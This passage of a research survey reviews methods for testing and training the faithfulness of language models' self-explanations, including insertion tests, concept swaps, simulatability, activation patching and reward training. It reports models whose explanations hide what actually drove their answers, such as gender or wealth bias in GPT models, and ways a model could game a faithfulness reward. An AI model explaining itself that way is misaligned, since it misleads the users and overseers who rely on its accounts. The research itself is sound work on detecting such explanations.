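Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) simplified CCT in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* by recording only whether each insertion changes the answer. Their version, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between two yes/no variables.

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Answer stays the same | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

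The insertion test uses only the top row and reports 4/20 = 20% unfaithful. Phi-CCT uses all four counts:

(16 × 72 − 4 × 8) / √(20 × 80 × 24 × 76) = 1120 / 1708 ≈ 0.66

An explainer that mentions every word gets a perfect 0% unfaithful on the insertion test, because it mentions all 20 influential words. It also mentions the other 80, so the numerator and denominator of the Phi-CCT formula are both zero and the correlation is undefined. It makes sense to score this as zero, because a mention that never varies carries no information. An explainer that mentions 95% of words regardless of their influence (19 of the 20 and 76 of the 80) gets 5% unfaithful on the insertion test and zero on Phi-CCT.

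Siegel and colleagues prove a general version of this. An explainer whose mentions are statistically independent of influence can still get a perfect score on the insertion test, but its expected Phi-CCT approaches zero as the number of insertions grows. This also makes Phi-CCT a candidate reward for training models to explain themselves.

Leaving out the probabilities makes little difference. Across the models and settings in the 2025 paper, Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT, compared with 9% for the insertion test. Most random insertions barely changed the probabilities, so the intermediate cases that motivated CCT were rare. Phi-CCT also works for commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

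### Model size and verbosity

The 2025 paper covers 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions per dataset. Within each family, larger models generally gave more faithful explanations, and faithfulness rose with accuracy on the task.

Comparing individual models is harder because Phi-CCT depends on how much an explanation mentions and on how often insertions change the prediction. Two invented explainers, one detailed and one terse, illustrate this.

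| | Detailed | Terse |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned | 80% | 50% |
| Other words mentioned | 10% | 1% |
| Phi-CCT if 20% of insertions are influential | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Phi-CCT if 1.4% are influential | 0.26 | 0.45 |

The 1.4% figure was measured for Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE. When influence is this rare, most of the words the detailed explainer mentions had no effect, so its score drops sharply and the ranking reverses, even though neither explainer has changed.

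To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues ask a model for explanations of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. They plot the share of influential words that the explanations mention against the share of other words they mention, and measure the area under the curve. This score, F-AUROC, is 0.5 for an uninformative explainer and 1 for a perfect one. If the two explainers in the table were one model with different length instructions, that model would score 0.87 no matter how rare influential words were.

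Larger models may score higher partly because they react to more sensible words, so the improvement with size need not reflect greater self-knowledge. In one trial, Qwen 2.5 72B read about a teacher warning her students and judged whether she wanted them to "exultantly enjoy a field trip". Inserting "exultantly" changed the answer, and the explanation mentioned the word. In another, inserting "greyish" before "building" moved the model from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment" on whether an older man was outdoors, but the explanation didn't mention the word. A model that simply cited whatever a person would find relevant would also mention "exultantly" and leave out "greyish". Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that, on common-sense tasks, an accurate model's real reasons and the plausible ones probably coincide.

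### Changing a concept instead of a word

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations by changing concepts in the input instead of words. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compares two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It prefers the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swap the genders and change nothing else, it prefers the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70%. None of the explanations mentions gender.

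They define two quantities for each concept in a question, then compare them:

- The causal effect is the KL divergence between the model's answers after and before a change to the concept, averaged over the possible changes.
- The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that cite the concept as an influence, averaged over the original and changed questions.
- Faithfulness is the correlation between the causal and explanation-implied effects across the question's concepts.

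For the nursing question, the swap raises the first applicant's probability from 0.26 to 0.70. Gender therefore has a causal effect of 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42, while its explanation-implied effect is zero.

GPT-4o lists the concepts in each question, suggests other values for them, rewrites the question and judges which concepts each explanation cites. The model being explained then answers every version of the question 50 times.

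Fifty answers give a noisy estimate, so Matton and colleagues fit one hierarchical Bayesian model to all the questions together. They assume that concepts in the same category, such as identity, have effects of similar size, though the direction can vary between questions. The model moves uncertain estimates towards what is typical for their category. A second hierarchical model estimates the correlations in the same way. The method therefore needs fewer answers, but it will probably understate a strong effect that occurs in only one question.

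The researchers tested three models on 30 questions from each of two datasets. BBQ contains ambiguous questions about two people, designed to reveal social bias. MedQA contains medical exam questions, and the researchers used only those that describe a patient. The table gives the faithfulness scores with 90% credible intervals.

| Model | BBQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
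| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Matton and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 gave more faithful explanations than the two more advanced models. They tested 30 questions, and the intervals overlap too much to establish a difference, so the result is weak evidence against the size trend found by Siegel and colleagues.

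The patterns of omission are more informative than the scores. One BBQ question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the question is who is "generally incompetent". All three models almost always chose "undetermined", and the two GPT models explained this by the question's ambiguity. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but both GPT models often chose the man who asked for help. The mention of a social group had apparently triggered their safety training, and their explanations left this out.

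The explanations also hid bias. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth so that the man who asked for help was rich, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to call him incompetent, but its explanations almost never cited wealth. Across the BBQ questions, both GPT models consistently cited what people were doing and left out their identity, regardless of how much each actually affected the models' answers.

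In one MedQA question, a cheerleader with signs of anorexia collapses at practice. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of only 0.07 and 0.10.

A model can score high despite an omission of this kind. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question even though wealth had an effect of 0.28 and only 2% of the explanations cited it. The question has only three concepts, and for the other two, the effects fitted the citation rates well. Claude scored 0.45 on the same question, although all three effects were 0.03. The score is a correlation, which compares only relative sizes, so it means little when no concept has much effect.

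### Predicting the model from its explanation

An explanation can cite the right concept and still mislead, for instance by getting the direction of that concept's effect wrong. Counterfactual simulatability is a stricter test that measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on changed inputs.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes for penguins too. Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions, and people inferred the answers from the explanation where they could. Two measures summarize the results:

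- Precision is the share of these inferences that match the model's actual answers.
- Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions that the explanation lets people answer, so it rewards explanations that cover varied cases.

The precision of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations was about 80% on tasks with two possible answers. GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork, then answered that pork belly would not be hard to find there. Precision didn't correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. Writing the explanation before the answer made no substantial difference.

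The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would have guessed with no explanation. Later studies therefore ask for two predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a protocol in which the predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and then sees the explanation as well. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made a similar comparison with both people and language models as predictors, and found that explanations helped.

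### A favourable result

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues ran a much larger version on 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions had two possible answers and came from seven existing datasets, on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Most changed questions were other real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Five smaller language models predicted the tested models' answers to 7,000 changed questions, with and without the explanation.

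Their measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 75% to 82.5%, NSG is 7.5/25 = 30%.

Explanations made the answers of all 18 models easier to predict, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11 to 37%). Perfect prediction was impossible because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. For one Qwen model, always predicting its most likely answer would have given an NSG of 78%, compared with 36% for the explanations.

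The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 5 to 15% of cases, most often with the smallest models, though the predictors may have got some of these questions wrong even without the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". With the genders swapped, it swerved into the men.

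Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. NSG fell in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and they conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the replacements still produced 88 to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from reasons that another capable model would also have given for the same answer.

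### Why the verdicts differ

An explanation can have a positive NSG even if it omits a factor the model uses. Suppose a model predicts heart disease from chest pain, age and sex, but its explanation cites only chest pain and age. A mention test that changes the patient's sex will count the explanation as unfaithful. NSG will still be positive, because a predictor given the explanation will predict the model's answers better for patients whose chest pain or age is different. Both results are correct, but checking for sex discrimination requires the mention test.

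The tests also change the input in different ways. The insertion test keeps only cases in which an added word flipped the answer, though a random adjective or adverb often shouldn't affect it. The test therefore collects odd behaviour that has no sensible explanation, like the response to "greyish". BBQ was likewise designed to provoke bias. Medical and financial records mostly test ordinary behaviour, where a plausible reason is likely to be a real one. NSG was lowest on the moral dilemmas, at 6%.

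Models also behave oddly in ordinary use. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search real conversations for surprising responses and test 5 to 15 edits of each prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut this to 1 in 30. Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read the tested model's activations did not improve Claude's predictions.

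Mayne and colleagues measured an average over ordinary records, so their result doesn't establish whether self-explanations would help with surprising behaviour of this kind. (Karvonen and colleagues also used their experiments to train models to predict their own behaviour.)

### What the tests can miss

Most of the mention tests look for the inserted word or another form of it. If "joyous" is inserted, an explanation that the horses are happy counts as an omission, while an explanation that "joyous" is irrelevant counts as a mention. Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 explanations by hand and found no paraphrases, but their small models were trained on short human explanations, and larger models write more freely. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to recognize mentions and found that this could introduce other errors. Matton and colleagues do use a language model for this,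 so their explanation-implied effects include its mistakes.

These tests can detect a cause only if they change it. Random insertions cover only adjectives and adverbs, and *Walk the Talk?* tests only the concepts that GPT-4o listed. Few researchers would have thought to rename parameters when looking for the cause of an arithmetic error. The agent's search covers a wider range of edits, for roughly one to two dollars per behaviour, but it is still limited to the edits the agent generates.

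Redundant reasons cause the same problem here as in deletion tests. The cheerleader calls herself "a fatty" and also refuses hospital meals, so removing either fact may barely change the model's answer, and an explanation that cites both would look unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several concepts at once.

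Changing several things at once makes it hard to tell which of them mattered. One of the breast cancer records describes a woman in her fifties who has not reached menopause. Changing only her age, to 75, makes the patient medically implausible, and the model may react to that. If the edit also changes her menopausal status, the effect can't be attributed to age alone. Mayne and colleagues found that applying Matton and colleagues' method to these records produced medically inconsistent patients. Their own records are realistic but can differ in two features, so they are better suited to prediction than to finding a cause. Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to filter out edits that changed several things, and their main conclusions were the same without the filter.

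A more basic objection, from Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, is that many such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that nobody can observe a model's true reasoning to settle what the tests measure. The objection is weak if the question is what the answer depends on, because changing the input and rerunning the model measures that directly. It is much stronger if the explanation is supposed to describe the steps the model took to reach its answer, because none of these tests would distinguish the two small networks that add the same three numbers in different orders.

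## Testing explanations by changing the reasoning or the internal state

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which raises the question of whether the answer depends on that text. This question doesn't arise for explanations written after the answer. Even when the answer does depend on the text, the text can still misdescribe what caused the answer.

Suppose a model compares the two applicants for the nursing job by listing their strengths and choosing the one with the longer list. Editing the lists changes the choice, so the answer depends on the written reasoning. But if gender determined which strengths the model listed, the text leaves out the real cause. Conversely, a model may write "17 × 3 = 51, and 51 + 4 = 55" after calculating 55 internally by the same two steps. The text describes the calculation correctly, but changing 51 to 61 in it may not affect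 the answer.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, summarize earlier work in which models often kept their answers after researchers cut the reasoning short or added errors to it. In other work, models followed biased hints in the prompt without mentioning them. The unchanged answers are hard to interpret because freely written reasoning contains redundant steps, and it is often unclear what the answer should be after an edit.

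### Edits with one correct consequence

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using tasks in which a fixed rule computes the answer from an intermediate structure. In one task, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking each rubric item true or false and then giving a score. Suppose three items are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and the model marks only the first two true, so the score should be 5. If the researchers change the second item to false and ask for the score again, it should be 3, whatever the student wrote.

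The other three tasks work the same way:

- Claim checking (AVeriTeC): the model answers yes/no questions about a claim, then gives a verdict on it.
- Table checking (TabFact): the model writes a database query, then decides whether a table supports a statement.
- Code tracing (CRUXEval): the model lists the values of a short program's variables step by step, then gives the output.

Somov and colleagues edited the model's structure in two ways, leaving the original input in the prompt each time. Corrections replaced a wrong structure with the right one, and counterfactual edits changed a correct structure so that it implied a different answer.

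They tested twelve open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and switched off the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen models. The table gives averages over all twelve.

| Task | Answer fits the model's own structure | Answer fits the edited structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Claim checking | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Table checking | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Code tracing | 46% | 30% | 23% |

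Somov and colleagues emphasize the gap between the first and last columns, and conclude that the structures influence the answers without reliably determining them. But the last column can never exceed the first, and random errors alone would produce a gap. A model that always used the rubric but added up the points wrongly 20% of the time would score 80% in the first two columns, and 64% in the last if its errors were independent. The middle column is easier to interpret. For table checking, it shows that answers fitted the edited queries more often than they fitted the models' own queries.

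For the largest model, Qwen 3 with 235 billion parameters, the results depended heavily on the task. Its scores fitted the edited rubrics 83% of the time, the same as before the edits. In code tracing, the rate fell from 74% to 17%. This is probably because, as Somov and colleagues suggest, the program and its input are still in the prompt, so a capable model can work out the output without the trace.

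Ignoring an edited trace may be sensible, because the standard prompt contained no warning that someone might have changed it on purpose. The result shows that the answer doesn't depend on the written trace, but the original trace may still have been accurate, since the model may have gone through the same steps again.

Telling the models to give the structure priority had mixed effects. For Qwen 3 8B, the strongest instruction raised the share of grading cases that passed both checks from 52% to 63%, but lowered the share in claim checking from 31% to 21%. Training the model to prefer responses that follow the edit raised the grading figure to 73%, while the claim-checking figure was 29%.

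Most models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections. Somov and colleagues take this to mean that models are easier to disrupt than to correct. But they made corrections only where the model had got the structure wrong, and those examples were probably harder, so the difference may have little to do with whether the edit was a correction or a counterfactual.

In another experiment, the model passed the structure to an external program that applied the rule. The gap between the first and last columns then fell below 3 percentage points in most cases. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty in applying the rule. That is plausible for small models adding up rubric points, but it doesn't fit code tracing well, because they argue that the larger Qwen models bypassed the trace in that task. With the external program, the model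 only has to copy the structure correctly. This works well for a teacher who wants to correct a rubric and get the right grade, but it doesn't show what the model relies on when it answers by itself.

### Shared concepts and their effect on the answer

If a model can reach the same answer with and without written reasoning, researchers can compare its internal states in the two cases. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics, logic and science questions. They ran each model once asking for an immediate answer and once with its own reasoning placed before the answer.

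At the position of the answer, they used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They then removed the features that were active in both runs from the direct run and measured the effect:

Δp = probability of the answer before removal − probability after removal

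If Δp is large, the direct answer depends on concepts that are also active after the model has written its reasoning. Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the reasoning is faithful.

The overlap between the two runs was fairly high, but it predicted Δp poorly, a weakness that probes share. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median Δp only 54% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

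Removing the shared features as a group lowered the answer's probability substantially, while removing the same number of randomly chosen features that were active in only one run had almost no effect. The effect of removing shared features was usually largest in the middle-to-late layers, and it was larger overall in larger models of the same family. In a case study, some shared concepts with a large effect did not appear in the written reasoning.

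It is less clear that Δp measures the faithfulness of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues kept only cases in which both runs gave the same answer, and they read the features at the position where the model gives its answer. Some of the shared features may therefore represent the answer itself, such as "option B". Removing them would make option B less likely regardless of the reasoning. Researchers could check this by giving the model false reasoning that leads to the same answer and seeing whether Δp falls.

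### Comparing the causes of the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank objected that many tests of written explanations measure only self-consistency, and proposed CC-SHAP. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) accept the objection in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* and extend the comparison to the model's internal states.

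They use activation patching, the same operation as the interchange interventions described earlier. It takes three runs:

- The clean run uses the original question and records the model's internal states.
- The corrupted run replaces a few words so that a different answer becomes correct.
- The patched run repeats the corrupted run, but with one state, at one token and one layer, copied from the clean run.

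Suppose the original answer has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.2 in the corrupted run and 0.7 in the patched run. The effect of the restored state is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, which is most of the probability that the corruption removed. Repeating this for every layer and every token from the first changed word onwards gives a grid of effects.

Yeo and colleagues compute one grid of effects for the answer and another for the explanation, averaged over the explanation's tokens. Their measure, Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity between the two grids. It is 1 when the effects are in the same proportions in both grids and about 0 when the patterns are unrelated.

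For example, with two tokens and two layers, the four effects on the answer might be (0.6, 0.1, 0.3, 0.0). If the effects on the explanation are (0.3, 0.05, 0.15, 0.0), the score is 1, because each is half the corresponding effect on the answer. If the effects on the explanation are instead (0.0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the score is 0.06/0.46 ≈ 0.13.

The corrupted input must still be a sensible question. Earlier work often added random noise to the numbers representing the words. When Yeo and colleagues tried this on a task with two possible answers, the model gave both about the same probability, which suggests that it could no longer do the task. Replacing words instead shifted the probability from one answer to the other.

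The tests covered three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, each in a base version and a chat version trained further to follow instructions. They used 100 examples each from CoS-E (common-sense questions), e-SNLI and ComVE. All the explanations came after the answers.

| Benchmark | 2B base | 2B chat | 9B base | 9B chat | 27B base | 27B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
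| e-SNLI | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| ComVE | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The chat version scored higher in all nine comparisons, and Yeo and colleagues conclude that chat models give more faithful explanations. But only the base models' prompts included solved examples, three in each, which may account for part of the difference. The base models' scores rose with size, while the 27B chat model scored slightly below the 9B one on two of the three benchmarks.

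Models whose explanations GPT-4o rated more plausible also tended to score higher. Yeo and colleagues rightly urge caution about this pattern because it is based on only six models.

They argue that patching is more reliable than Shapley values, which require running the model on strange combinations of words. In their comparison on ComVE, patching gave the replaced words more importance than the rest in nearly 95% of cases, and Shapley values did so much less often. But this result partly follows from the method itself, because patching measures recovery from a change to those words, and copying their early states back nearly undoes the change.

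A more serious limitation is that the score ignores what the explanation means. In the nursing example, the states that carry the applicants' genders could drive both the choice and the justification, perhaps by making the model praise the woman's energy. The two grids would then match well, even though the explanation hid the effect of gender. Causal Faithfulness still measures consistency, but between two sets of internal causes instead of two outputs. It can reveal that an explanation arose from causes unrelated to the answer, but a high score doesn't show that the explanation is true.

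Scores from internal interventions can also depend on technical choices. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* examines three published circuits, which are small sets of model components that supposedly perform a task. Experiments test a circuit by disabling the model's other components, and the paper identifies six ways in which these experiments often differ. It finds that the scores are highly sensitive to these differences.

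### Descriptions that identify a state without explaining it

A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is meant to put an internal state into words. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short English description, and another copy reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. For three Claude models, the reconstructed activations captured roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

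Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that every clause is true. Their example description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The second network may need only the first clause. If so, the reconstruction would be just as good if the second clause were deleted or replaced with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

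In practice, a false clause would often change the reconstruction a little, so the score would depend on how far the new wording moved the rebuilt activation, which isn't the same as whether the clause was true. Anthropic's researchers removed individual claims from descriptions and found that removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, so there is some reward for truth. But false claims on a related subject helped more than false claims on an unrelated one, and all the tested claims were about the input text, not about what the model was doing with it. The rate of invented details stayed flat during training.

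The argument seems right, and it resembles the problem with CAuSE, whose swap loss would not change if GPT-2 printed "green" for "black". But it concerns what the training score can establish, and doesn't show that the descriptions are usually wrong. Anthropic's researchers also treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods.

One such check is to change the state and see what the model does. In one experiment, a description of the model's state at a line break in a poem included the claim that the next line would end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld propose testing other claims this way and labeling them unverified until they pass.

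A successful intervention supports some claims better than others. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. Replacing it with one for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the answer depended on which state the feature represented, but showing that the model answers other geography questions the same way would require interventions on those questions too.

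Researchers can also remain unsure what a state represents. Suppose they describe a state as the model's belief that it is being tested, and the state weakens when they make the prompt more realistic. This result fits their description, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial wording would weaken too. To distinguish these interpretations, the researchers would need prompts on which the two differ, such as a real user's request that happens to look like a test question.

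The same gap can limit what people learn from other tools. Anthropic found that when descriptions from interpretability tools mentioned both a feature of a prompt and a behaviour of the model, they almost never included a causal link between the two, so an AI agent trying to predict the behaviour had to guess the connection.

### Testing the tests

All these measures would be easier to judge if researchers had explanations they already knew were faithful or unfaithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) introduces Causal Diagnosticity, a method that creates such explanations by changing the information a model has learned.

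To test a measure of faithfulness, researchers give one copy of a model the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy the false information that she is a lawyer. When asked "Is Rihanna a singer?", both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. For the first copy, a good measure should score this explanation higher than the one about a lawyer.

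Diagnosticity is the share of such pairs that a measure ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. Random scores would get 0.5. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava introduced the false facts through the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves so that each one mentioned the right fact.

The table gives results for three tasks, with Qwen 2.5 7B first and Gemma 2 9B second in each cell. The first three measures count an explanation as more faithful if damaging it lowers the probability of the answer more. The paraphrasing measure counts it as more faithful if the probability falls less, since harmless rewording shouldn't affect the answer.

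| Measure | What it does | Fact checking | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | replaces the explanation with dots | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early answering | cuts the explanation short | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | inserts errors | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | rewords the explanation | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
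| CC-SHAP | compares word contributions | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| Simulatability | checks whether the explanation helps predict the answer | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

Filler tokens was the only measure that reliably beat chance. CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank proposed as a step beyond consistency, was close to chance on most tasks. A fourth task used analogies about capital cities, but Zaman and Srivastava consider its results unreliable. On that task, the models had not adopted the false facts, and they assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one in fewer than half of the pairs.

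Measures that record how far the probability moved usually did better than those that record only whether the answer changed. With Qwen on fact checking, the filler-token measure scored 0.83 when it used the change in probability and 0.50 when it used only whether the answer changed.

The poor result for simulatability doesn't contradict the favourable findings of Mayne and colleagues, whose predictors had to work out the model's answer to a changed question. Here, the predictor only had to give the answer to the original question. Both explanations reveal that answer by saying that Rihanna is not a singer, so they almost inevitably tie.

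The ranking of the measures changed between versions of *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. In the February 2025 version, no measure beat chance across all models and tasks, and paraphrasing was the most reliable. Filler tokens scored 0.28 with Gemma on fact checking, compared with 0.89 in the final version. Counting ties as half explains why simulatability rose from nearly zero to 0.5, but not why the filler-token score rose. The final version notes that it matters a great deal whether a measure counts only falls in probability or changes in either direction, which may partly explain that increase.

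Causal Diagnosticity partly answers the self-consistency objection, because it checks measures against a fact the researchers planted in advance. But it depends on the model actually using that fact, and the pairs test only one kind of unfaithfulness, in which the explanation contains a reason that conflicts with what the model has been told. Filler tokens may do well simply because an explanation that fits the model's information makes the model more confident in its answer.

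An explanation of a hiring decision that omits the influence of gender is a different case, because every statement in it may be true. The insertion test is meant to detect such omissions, but Causal Diagnosticity can't evaluate this test, because it has the model write a new explanation after each change instead of using the prepared pair. Evaluating tests that detect omissions would require models with a known hidden influence and pairs of explanations in which only one mentions that influence.

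## Training language models to name the real causes of their answers

An intervention test can detect when gender changes a model's choice of nurse but the explanation leaves gender out. The same test can be used to train the model. The experimenter changes the prompt, records whether the answer changes, and rewards the model when its explanation agrees with the result. This method doesn't need explanations written by people, which would teach the model to give the reasons a person would give. The reward also doesn't depend on which answer the model gives, so a model could keep preferring women as long as its explanation cited gender.

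An earlier method worked on the other side of the relation and trained the answer to depend on the written reasoning. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, found that GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when they gave it altered reasoning that should have led to a different one. Their method, FRODO, uses two small models. The first learns to write reasoning, from pairs in which a correct chain of steps is preferable to an irrelevant one or one that leads elsewhere. The second reads the question and the reasoning and gives the answer. It has three losses:

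- answer loss = −log P(correct answer | question, correct reasoning)
- counterfactual loss = −log P(other answer | question, altered reasoning)
- ranking loss, which should make the correct answer score higher after the correct reasoning than after the altered reasoning

FRODO was 2 to 3 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, and its answers responded 4.5% better to altered reasoning. The paper's formula for the ranking loss has a sign error that would push the scores in the wrong direction.

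FRODO makes the reasoning matter, but the reasoning can still leave out the real cause, as in the nursing example.

### Mentioning a word only when it mattered

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned the insertion test into a reward. In their example, a model judges why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and answers "to be helpful". When "secretly" is inserted before "stayed", it answers "to take credit". Because the answer changed, the new explanation should mention "secretly". If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

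reward = 1 if influence and mention agree, otherwise 0

The model writes 16 explanations for each prompt, and training makes the explanations with above-average reward more likely. Half of the insertions in the data changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would get an average reward of 0.5.

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on e-SNLI and on questions about social situations. They inserted either random words or biased hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Before training, Phi-CCT, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation, was near zero. After training, it was 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen on random words, and 0.664 and 0.607 on hints. The best score on tasks left out of training was 0.691. Because Phi-CCT depends on how often insertions influence the answer,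 these scores from balanced data are not comparable with those from unbalanced tests.

Cheah and colleagues also used supervised training to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For random words, the correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from −0.01 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But learning to predict this influence evidently did not teach the models to state it when explaining an answer, since they often wrote that the word had not affected it.

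The comparison on hints is less reliable. The paper gives the supervised models the same two scores as the reward-trained ones (0.664 and 0.607) and the same best score on new tasks (0.691). These three matches look like a copying error, so the claim that reward training transfers better to new tasks is hard to accept.

Transfer between kinds of insertion was weak. After training only on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on hints, about the score it would get by mentioning 59% of the influential hints and 41% of the others. Training Llama on hints did not help it with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues suggest that Llama had partly learned an abstract rule connecting influence to mention, but one positive result out of four is weak evidence for that.

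They checked for two ways a model could game the reward: keeping its explanations short to avoid mentioning anything by accident, or copying long stretches of the prompt to be sure of including the inserted word. Explanations did get shorter, mostly when they left the word out. Copying did not increase noticeably when the model correctly mentioned the word. A third loophole remains, because an explanation that denies the word's influence still counts as mentioning it. Such a denial would earn the reward exactly when it was false.

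A more serious concern is that the influence labels come from the model before training, and an insertion that changed its answer then may no longer do so afterwards. Cheah and colleagues warn that part of the gain may come from the answers drifting towards the old labels. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether the final scores use the old answers or the new ones.

### Reasoning that lets another model predict the answer

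Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Their reward comes from a simulator, a second language model that tries to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. With planted hints, the training works like this:

- The model answers a question containing a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and answers it again without the hint.
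- The simulator reads the first question, the reasoning and the first answer, then predicts the second answer.
- If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
- Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

The loss for one question is:

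loss = −R log P(good reasoning and answer) − 0.4 R log(1 − P(bad reasoning and answer))

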